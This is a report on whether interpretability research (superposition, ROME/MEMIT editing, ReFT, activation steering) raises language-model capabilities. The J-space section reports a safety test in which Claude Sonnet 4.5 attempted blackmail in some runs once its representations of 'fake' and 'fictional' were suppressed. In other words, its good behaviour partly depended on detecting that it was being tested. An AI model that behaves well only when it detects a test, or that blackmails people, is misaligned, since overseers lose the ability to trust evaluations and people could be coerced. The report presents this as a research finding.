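Hobbhahn and Chan used superposition as their example of a finding that could have very large effects, both good and bad. They wrote that a major breakthrough could greatly improve people's understanding of language models, but could also lead to more efficient architectures, for instance by cutting the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They gave no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as an illustration of how large the gain might be.

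Understanding superposition would not automatically make a model more efficient. Superposition already packs many features into fewer dimensions, so giving each feature its own dimension would require a larger network. In the pentagon example, the network would need five dimensions instead of two.

Developers are more likely to save computation by exploiting the fact that most features are absent from any given input. A developer who knew which computations an input needed could skip the rest. Mixture-of-experts models already do something similar by running only part of the network for each token. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might help explain why these models perform well, but that would explain an existing design rather than provide a new one.

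In a footnote, Hobbhahn and Chan rated sparse coding schemes, such as SAEs, as less risky than a general method of decoding overlapping features, but they gave no reason. One plausible reason is that an SAE only describes activations after the model has computed them, so it doesn't show a developer how to compute them more efficiently. A general decoding method might reveal how the network calculates with overlapping features, which is closer to what a designer needs.

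Others in 2023 disagreed about whether the risk was worth taking. Nanda called superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and said that understanding it better was well worth the side effects on capability. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* expected solving superposition to do more harm than good, unless human-level AI was so close that the short-term benefits for alignment mattered more.

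### What researchers have done with superposition

The best-known result of this research is a set of analysis tools, including SAEs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, links the motivation for these tools to superposition. Some researchers now also use SAEs to choose training data, but this does not give models a more efficient architecture based on superposition.

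Researchers also use the toy model to test new tools, because they know in advance which features it contains. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms and checks whether the method recovers the known ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses SAEs to measure how much superposition a network has.

The research could also make models more reliable by making them harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that, in experiments with 100 features in 20 dimensions, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network was fooled, and making the network harder to fool also changed the amount of superposition. If this held in large models, developers might be able to make them more robust by reducing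 superposition, though they would then have to store fewer features or use more dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still studies the link in toy models.

These findings don't confirm the prediction of a tenfold saving, but they don't refute it either, because the people who use superposition to analyse networks are not the ones most likely to design a more efficient architecture. The evidence so far supports the footnote's narrower claim that sparse dictionaries would mainly help people analyse models.

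### Finding the parts of a model that reason

The commenter who worried about superposition also worried about research that locates optimisation algorithms inside networks. A trained network might contain a procedure that compares possible plans and picks the one that best serves some goal. Researchers who found it could check what the goal was, which would be very useful for alignment, but they might also learn how to make its search faster or more thorough. The commenter thought the potential gain in capability was so large that such results should go only to the alignment teams at AI companies and a trusted group outside them.

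One finding is related to this worry, although it does not locate an optimisation algorithm. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of representations that Anthropic's Claude models use for flexible reasoning. They estimated how changes to the residual stream at each layer affect the words a model later produces, averaged over many contexts. This gave them directions linked to words the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them. They call the space these directions describe the J-space. It typically holds about 25 concepts at a time, according to thezvi's summary of the paper, *No Space Like J-Space*.

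Changing these representations changes the model's reasoning. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Claude changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. When they suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer reason in several steps, write summaries or compose rhymes, as The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports.

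This is a general finding about how a model reasons, and it comes from commercial models rather than toy ones. If it helps developers improve reasoning, they would not first have to check whether it applies to a large model. They could, for example, look for training examples that make better use of the J-space.

The Decoder describes a use in safety testing. In a test that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed these words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on detecting the test.

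It is unclear whether anyone has used the finding to make a model more capable. The paper goes beyond reading the representations and includes a training method, Counterfactual Reflection Training, but a training method can change a model's behaviour without improving its general abilities. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an IBM article (Bergmann, 2026), predicts in its subtitle that the research "could transform how we train LLMs", but this doesn't show that anyone has used it that way. The paper appeared only in July 2026, and Anthropic could apply the finding to its own models without announcing it.

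## Editing stored facts and training small representation edits

The findings from small models had few practical uses, but two other lines of interpretability research produced methods that change ordinary language models. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) rewrites a single fact in a model's weights. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small edit to the model's activations so the model does better at a whole type of task.

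### How ROME locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the second run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
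3. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one saved activation. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carries information the model needs.

The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt.

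### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The activation that enters the matrix is a key k, which identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a value, which holds the subject's properties. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle and a new value v:

- For the key, it averages the MLP's activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over several short texts that end with the name.
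- For the value, it searches for a v that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".

It then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the team estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by the inverse of C makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys use. The change has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

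A memory with two-number keys and values shows how this works. Suppose that W returns every key unchanged, that C has no effect, and that the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). The memory returns (1, 0), which stands for Seattle, and we want it to return (0, 1), which stands for Paris. The difference v − Wk is (−1, 1), so the formula gives

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
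| Change | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| W′ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). A subject with the key (0, 1), at right angles to the Space Needle's, keeps its old value. But a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the Space Needle's key, so its value moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), which is 60 per cent of the Space Needle's shift. A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep keys apart, but some overlap remains, and every edit can slightly disturb other facts.

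In one test, Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model described him as a physician even when the prompt used different words, and credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still said that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas two rival methods changed his field to medicine too. The model made up the vaccine claim, and the team warns that an edited model will guess plausible facts that have no basis. ROME also edits a fact in only one direction, so a prompt that asks for Seattle's iconic landmark needs a separate edit.

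### What MEMIT added

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its designers meant it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to train them. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It calculates one change for the whole batch:

change = E K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of E are the differences between the new values and what the matrix currently returns for those keys. C₀ is a scaled-up version of C that represents the old facts. ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new facts, so it allows small errors in the new facts to protect the old ones. It also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model).

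The table compares the two methods on GPT-J using CounterFact, a collection of false statements the ROME team wrote to test editing. The first two scores are the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the new answer to the true one. The last is the percentage in which it still prefers the true answer for a similar subject.

| Edits | Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Similar facts kept |
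|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| 1 | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| 1 | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| 10,000 | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| 10,000 | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

After 10,000 edits, ROME did no better than a coin toss on any of the three. It had already begun to degrade at 32.

MEMIT can also add true facts, which is the clearest gain in capability from either method. On 10,000 factual questions, MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent, while fine-tuning on the same facts raised it to 69.6 per cent. MEMIT barely changed the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. It took about seven and a half hours to make the 10,000 edits, compared with about half an hour for fine-tuning, though the team had not optimised its code.

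### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

If causal tracing explains why ROME works, edits should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. They traced each fact, edited it separately in nine layers, and compared the tracing results with how well the edits worked.

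The strength of the tracing effect explained 1.6 per cent of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits succeeded. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and three other editing methods, and tracing never explained more than about an additional 3 per cent of the variation.

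They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds its output to a running total. A fact could therefore be editable in many layers even though it is stored in only a few. Editing with ROME at any layer they tested except the last almost completely changed the answer to the original prompt.

Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for ROME. Knowing where a particular fact is stored contributes little to the choice of layer. Averaged over many facts, tracing did point to a range of layers that works well, but a developer could have found it by trying each layer in turn. Later users don't need to trace anything. For instance, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, used the default layer in a software package. ROME's formula also builds on earlier work, since the idea of a matrix as a memory dates from 1972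 and researchers had already used a similar edit on image networks.

Hase and colleagues do credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Earlier research on MLPs as memories also suggested which matrix to change. Interpretability therefore contributed to the design, but ROME's success is not good evidence for its account of where facts are stored.

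If knowing where a model does something is a poor guide to changing it, many circuit findings will be less useful than they look, both for improving models and for making them safer. However, Hase and colleagues tested only two models and only simple facts, and they think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually.

### What repeated edits do to a model

A developer who wanted to keep a model up to date would have to edit it again and again. In early 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that a long series of ROME or MEMIT edits first erodes a model's knowledge slowly and then destroys it. Newer results put numbers on the damage to general ability:

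- *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested up to 100 medical edits in sequence. LLaMA models edited with MEMIT fell to zero on general-knowledge questions and on GSM8K's maths problems, and produced strings of random punctuation. AlphaEdit, a later method that confines changes to directions the old facts don't use, preserved most abilities.
- Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits. MEMIT reduced the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B only from 62.8 to 60.5 per cent, but reduced Mistral-7B to 24.3, about what guessing would give. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B to 27.5.
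- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after 2,000 edits in sequence.

The usual tests of editing can miss this damage. In Anand's experiments, the models whose scores had fallen to chance still gave the new answer for every edited fact. Even the model that lost only two points on MMLU had become worse at deciding whether to answer from a document that contradicts its stored facts. When Anand gave it correct, outdated and misleading documents together, its accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent before editing to 45.4 per cent after. A cautious form of ordinary fine-tuning harmed this skill nearly as much without changing the MMLU score, so the problem is not limited to interpretability methods. The study is a single-author preprint, and its results for AlphaEdit conflict with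 those of *Beyond Memorization*, which used far fewer edits.

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the collapse, based on an upper limit on how large the weights can grow after t edits. The part of this limit that editing adds grows in proportion to t for methods like MEMIT, which ignore earlier edits, and with the logarithm of t for methods like AlphaEdit, which take them into account. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits thus multiplies the added part by ten for MEMIT but raises it by only about a third for AlphaEdit. If a developer makes all the edits as one batch, the limit does not grow. They also give an update rule that handles facts one by one and, apart from rounding errors, ends with the same weights as a single batch.

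Making all the edits in a single batch may not be safe either. This still worked at 10,000 edits in the earlier paper's tests, but *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit substantially damaged performance on maths, sentiment analysis and logical inference. The two papers used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

Other recent methods withstand more edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices. Protecting these directions preserved much of a model's general ability over as many as 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits a separate memory for short sequences of words instead of the main weights. After 5,000 edits, its model kept over 96 per cent of its average score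 on six general tasks. But in all this work, a method succeeds if the model loses little of its ability. Casper named model editing as an exception to his rule that interpretability tools tend to reduce performance, but the exception does not hold for long series of edits with the best-known methods.

### From an interpretability test to a training method

ReFT began as a way to test whether a network represents a concept in particular directions among its activations. The test swaps activations between two runs, as in the search for circuits, but copies only the part along those directions. If h is the activation in the first run and s the activation in the second, the result is

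h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Rh measures how far h extends along each chosen direction, and Rs does the same for s. Rᵀ turns the difference between them back into a full-sized activation, leaving everything outside those directions unchanged. If the model's answer changes as predicted, those directions probably encode the concept.

The paper that introduced the method, *ReFT* (2024), replaces the second run with something the model can learn. Its main version, called LoReFT, is

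h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

- h is an activation, a list of d numbers at a chosen layer and position.
- R is a matrix with r rows of d numbers. Each row is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, and r is usually much smaller than d.
- W is another matrix of the same size, and b is a list of r numbers. Together they set a target for each direction.

Training adjusts R, W and b to improve performance on a task. The model's own weights stay fixed, including the MLP matrix labeled W in ROME.

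In the steering example at the start, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1) had a reading of 2 along it. If W is zero and b is 5, the target reading is always 5, so LoReFT adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (3.8, 3.4), the same result as adding a fixed steering vector. But the activation (3, 4) already has a reading of 5, so LoReFT doesn't change it, whereas the fixed vector would raise its reading to 8. When W is not zero, the target depends on h.

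### How ReFT compares with LoRA

The usual alternative to full fine-tuning that uses less compute is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two small matrices and adds their product to one of the model's weight matrices. In the table, the commonsense score is the average accuracy on eight sets of questions, and the arithmetic score is the average accuracy on four. The instruction-following score is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

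| Model and task | LoRA score | LoReFT score | Parameters trained, LoRA | Parameters trained, LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, commonsense | 74.7 | 80.2 | 0.826% | 0.031% |
| Llama-3 8B, commonsense | 80.8 | 86.6 | 0.700% | 0.026% |
| LLaMA-7B, arithmetic | 46.9 | 42.6 | 0.826% | 0.031% |
| LLaMA-13B, arithmetic | 51.1 | 49.6 | 0.670% | 0.025% |
| Llama-2 7B, instructions | 81.5 | 85.6 | 0.125% | 0.004% |

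LoReFT trained about 27 to 32 times fewer parameters than LoRA. It did clearly better on commonsense and instruction-following tasks but worse on arithmetic. The paper suggests that arithmetic suffers because the model has to write out its reasoning. LoReFT edits only a fixed number of positions in the prompt, so its influence fades as the answer gets longer. This is a serious weakness for improving today's models, because leading models solve hard problems by reasoning at length.

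The commonsense results also somewhat overstate LoReFT's advantage. The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, so nobody tuned the two methods together. DoRA, an improved version of LoRA, scored 85.2 on the Llama-3 test, so LoReFT leads it by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.8 over LoRA. However, *ReFT* says that many earlier papers tuned their methods on the test questions, which would favour the older methods.

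LoReFT trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, but this hardly changes the hardware a company needs for training, because LoRA already trains under 1 per cent of the model and both methods still have to run the whole model. The saving is more useful to a company that stores thousands of customised versions. At 16 bits per number, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, a LoRA edit about 0.12 and a LoReFT edit about 0.004. When the model is in use, LoReFT adds a small computation to every request, which LoRA avoids if a developer merges its changes into the weights.

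LoReFT taught Llama-2 7B to follow instructions using only 1,000 examples and 18 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The model then followed instructions about as well as one fully fine-tuned on 64 times as much data. Such a small edit probably elicits an ability the model already has rather than creating a new one.

### Which method carries more capability risk

ReFT is more likely than ROME or MEMIT to make models more capable, mainly because it can improve performance on any task for which a developer has training examples. ROME and MEMIT change particular facts stored in a model, and even 10,000 new facts do not make it better at maths or programming. A developer who needs a model to use current information can also put that information in the prompt.

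ReFT also has the stronger link to interpretability. Its formula follows directly from an experiment on how models represent concepts, and *ReFT* presents the method as a way for interpretability research to improve models, which it says the field often struggles to do. That meets the standard of evidence set out at the start. However, the method did not depend on any discovery about what a particular model represents. The team took a tool for testing explanations and trained it to raise a score. The 2023 ranking is based on how general and how new a finding is, so it could easily miss a risk of this kind.

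The counterfactual contribution is smaller than the full gain. The paper also tests a simpler version, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and the right angles that came from the interpretability experiment:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

The paper notes that DiReFT resembles LoRA applied to activations instead of weights, so an engineer who knew LoRA might have arrived at it without the experiment. On commonsense questions with LLaMA-7B, LoRA scored 74.7, DiReFT 79.0 and LoReFT 80.2. In this comparison, the parts taken from interpretability account for only 1.2 points of LoReFT's 5.5-point lead over LoRA. But the idea of changing activations came partly from earlier work on steering, so interpretability probably deserves more credit than the comparison gives it.

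Other researchers have used both methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME's edit to a state-space model. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) used the ReFT team's public software alongside LoRA to train models on debating arguments, and *HEFT* (2025) lists extensions for training across several organisations and for combining skills. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats LoReFT as a competitive baseline. These are all research uses on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They are not evidence that any company has put ROME, MEMIT or ReFT into a product. Users of a closed model could not easily tell if a company had done so, since an edited weight matrix has the same size and runs at the same speed as the original.

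## Steering a model's activations to draw out reasoning

ReFT trains a new edit for each task, but the simplest form of steering needs no training because it only averages activations the model already produces. Researchers have used both this form and trained versions of steering to get better answers without changing the models' weights. Some of the gains in mathematics are large, but a good prompt often does as well or better.

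### Making a steering vector

The researcher collects two sets of examples, such as careful and careless answers, runs the model on both, and saves the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second:

w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)

Suppose the careful answers give activations of (3, 6) and (5, 4), and the careless ones (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is w = (3, 4). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Averaging removes most of the quirks of single examples, but any consistent difference between the sets ends up in the vector. If the careful answers are also longer, the vector will partly encode answer length.

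The researcher then chooses the strength of the steering, which is the length of the added vector. Weak steering changes nothing, and very strong steering makes the text incoherent. No theory gives the best strength, so researchers search for it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sets the vector's length to a multiple c of the average length of the activations on the second set. If that average is 50 and c is 0.1, the added vector has length 5. Scaling by the average makes values of c comparable between layers and models whose activations differ in size.

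### Inference-time intervention

An early demonstration, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's written answers. The two figures are not fully comparable, since a probe that guesses is right half the time, but the gap suggested that the activations contained information the model was not using in its answers.

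The team trained a probe on every attention head and selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model wrote, they changed the output of each selected head to

head output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α is the steering strength. After trying a range of values, they chose α = 15.

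The main score rewards answers that are both true and informative, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Steering along the difference between averages also worked better than steering along the probes' own directions. In one comparison on LLaMA-7B, the model scored 30.5 per cent without steering, 34.8 per cent with the probe directions and 42.3 per cent with the difference between averages.

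Even in this first study, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering. When each method could use only 5 per cent of the questions, steering raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent, while the examples raised it to 49.5 per cent. Combining the two raised it to 51.4 per cent.

### Steering base models to reason

Reasoning is a more valuable target. A thinking model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers make one from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The two main methods are reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and distillation, which trains the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

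*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) showed that steering could change how two distilled models reasoned, though both had already learned to reason. On 50 new tasks, adding the corresponding vector made a model backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often, and subtracting it made the model do so less often.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether base models could do the same steps if something prompted them at the right moment. Their method has four stages:

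1. They had thinking models answer 12,102 questions, split the reasoning into 430,122 sentences, and averaged the activations over each sentence.
2. They trained a small SAE on these averages. Most SAEs have far more features than an activation has numbers, but these had between 5 and 50, and at most three could be active for a sentence. Each feature therefore acted as a category of reasoning step. A language model named the categories from example sentences, with titles such as "Applying Known Formulas".
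3. For each category, they searched for a vector that made the base model more likely to write the thinking model's next sentence and less likely to write its own. They also trained one general vector on complete answers, to capture the overall style.
4. The base model then wrote its answer while the thinking model read along. At each token, the SAE picked the most active category from the thinking model's activations, and the method added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

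The steering vectors were trained rather than calculated as a difference between average activations, but the base model's weights stayed the same. The steered and unsteered base models received the same prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The team tested five pairs of models on GSM8K's school maths problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500. All the thinking models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1 except QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

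| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered base | Thinking | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled Llama 8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled Qwen 14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled Qwen 32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% | 9.8% |
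| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% | 12.0% |

The gap recovered is the steered model's gain over the base model divided by the thinking model's gain over the base model. For the last pair, that is (84.4 − 63.4)/(86.4 − 63.4) = 21/23 ≈ 91 per cent. The results are less precise than this figure suggests, since the same base model scored 59.4 in one comparison and 63.4 in another.

The results on GSM8K are harder to interpret because most base models had little room to improve. Steering recovered 82 per cent of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and its distilled version, but this was a rise from only 92.6 to 94.4, compared with the distilled version's 94.8. Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain, from 37.8 to 63.4, although steering barely helped it on the harder problems.

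A 2026 revision of the paper covers nine pairs and shows a much sharper difference between the two kinds of training. Steering recovered about 76 per cent of the gap to models trained with reinforcement learning, with 5 to 12 per cent of tokens steered, but only about 11 per cent of the gap to distilled models. The revised figures don't support the first version's suggestion that distillation, too, might mainly teach a model when to use steps it could already perform. Either distillation teaches a base model things it could not do before, or this method fails to draw out abilities the model already had.

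The revision also checks the categories. When the team trained the SAE for one model five times from different starting points, an average of 93 per cent of the features matched between runs. A person also named the 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels, and their names fully matched eight of the labels and partly matched six.

### What the thinking model still supplied

The steered base model did not reason on its own, because the thinking model determined which category came next and when to apply it. At each steered token, the method tried several steering strengths and several stretches of recent text to steer, then kept the resulting token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability.

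Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain far too little information to answer hundreds of different problems, so the base model must be doing the reasoning. This argument is convincing for the vectors alone but less so for the whole system, because the thinking model also chose among candidate tokens throughout the answer, and those choices could carry information about the solution.

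Three further tests with QwQ-32B on MATH500 measured what each part of the steering contributed. The general vector alone raised the base model's score from 63.4 to 76.8 per cent, closing 58 per cent of the gap to the thinking model. Adding the category vectors at random moments gave 77.8 per cent, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2. Applying the correct category vectors at the correct moments gave 84.4. So a general push towards the thinking model's style produced most of the gain, and the interpretable categories and their timing added about seven points.

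The system would make little sense as a product, because anyone who runs it needs the thinking model and could just use that. The study matters for capability risk because it suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform. If so, a developer may be able to get much of the benefit of that training more cheaply.

### Steering without a thinking model

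Other researchers have obtained large gains without a second model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector for each layer. The steered models performed as well on standard maths benchmarks as models whose weights had all been trained with reinforcement learning.

Such an edit adds one vector per layer. In a model with 64 layers, activations of 5,000 numbers and 32 billion weights, the vectors total 320,000 numbers, equal to 0.001 per cent of the number of weights. Training them takes much less memory than training the whole model, but the model still has to generate many attempts at each problem. The paper tested only a narrow range of training settings and warns that other tasks may need more capacity than the vectors provide.

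The method also needs problems with known answers. To avoid this requirement, *Label-free steering* (2026) computes the reward from the model's own attempts at unlabelled questions.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that such a vector in the last layer mostly changes the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector in the second-to-last layer raises the probability of words that describe a process and symbols that structure the text. The vectors also work in other models of the same family, so people could reuse vectors that someone else trained.

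If part of the effect comes from the first word, a user could type that word instead of steering the model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that suitable opening words make base models reason more accurately, and not just because the answers become longer. It also describes earlier work that found good reasoning in base models by trying different first tokens. Because there are other easy ways to get the same behaviour, steering adds less to models' capabilities than it otherwise would.

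Two studies from 2026 rely more on interpretability. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* used an SAE to find features that differed between when a model answered directly and when it was prompted to reason step by step. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, strengthening a single feature at the first step of the answer matched or beat the step-by-step prompt and produced shorter answers. This intervention helped little when the model was already reasoning.

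In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) found a steering direction without using examples of reasoning. They had models answer maths problems directly, then identified a direction that separates correct attempts from incorrect ones, and a few attention heads that carry it. Steering those heads raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 16 percentage points across three model families. The same vectors worked on other maths benchmarks without adjustment.

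The steered models came close to the accuracy of step-by-step prompting while writing 20 to 70 per cent fewer tokens. Someone who already uses step-by-step prompts would therefore need less compute but wouldn't get more accurate answers.

### New ability or elicitation

Most of this evidence points to elicitation of existing abilities. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies skills already latent in the base model, because such a small edit can reproduce its effect. Research outside interpretability suggests the same. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* cites one study that found reinforcement learning mainly makes existing lines of reasoning more likely, and another in which even random rewards improved some models.

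Even a small edit could make a model combine existing steps in a way that no prompt would have produced, and the combination might solve problems the model could not solve before. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the unsteered model can also solve the problems the steered model solves, for example with a better prompt or many attempts. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

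Elicitation can affect risk even if it gives the model no new abilities. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires expensive hardware and expertise. Once someone has made a steering vector, which is a small file, anyone with the model's weights can add it while the model runs. A developer might publicly release a base model, judging it safe because it reasons badly, and users could then remove much of that weakness at almost no cost.

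This risk is limited because people who use a model only through a company's website or API usually can't alter its activations. The leading models are also already trained to reason, so steering may have little left to draw out. The LLaMA-3.3-70B result is consistent with this, since the feature helped mainly when the model was not yet reasoning. Steering is therefore likely to improve capabilities most in publicly released base models and for abilities their developers have not trained, and least in frontier models.

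All of these studies use the control steering provides to raise maths scores. Kross had expected that control to make steering one of the less dangerous areas.

### Where prompting and fine-tuning do better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, early 2025) compared steering with other methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The steered model had to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0.

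The team tried 14 steering strengths for each method and concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. On this test, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
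|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a simpler relative of LoReFT) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly scored highest, and its lead was wider in the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for the difference between averages hardly improved. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. A direction that detects a property well can thus be almost useless for changing it, even though it is mathematically possible to use it for both.

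Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs because the features' automatic labels often described them badly. They instead matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. SAE steering then came close to LoRA's score but still trailed prompting. They also point out that the comparison favours prompting, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

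*AxBench* is only indirect evidence about capability because it tests control over content, and a model that can work the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer isn't more capable. Its results don't contradict the maths gains above, since base models aren't trained to follow instructions and prompts may work less well on them. But the results do show why a steered model should be compared with a prompted one as well as with the unsteered model.

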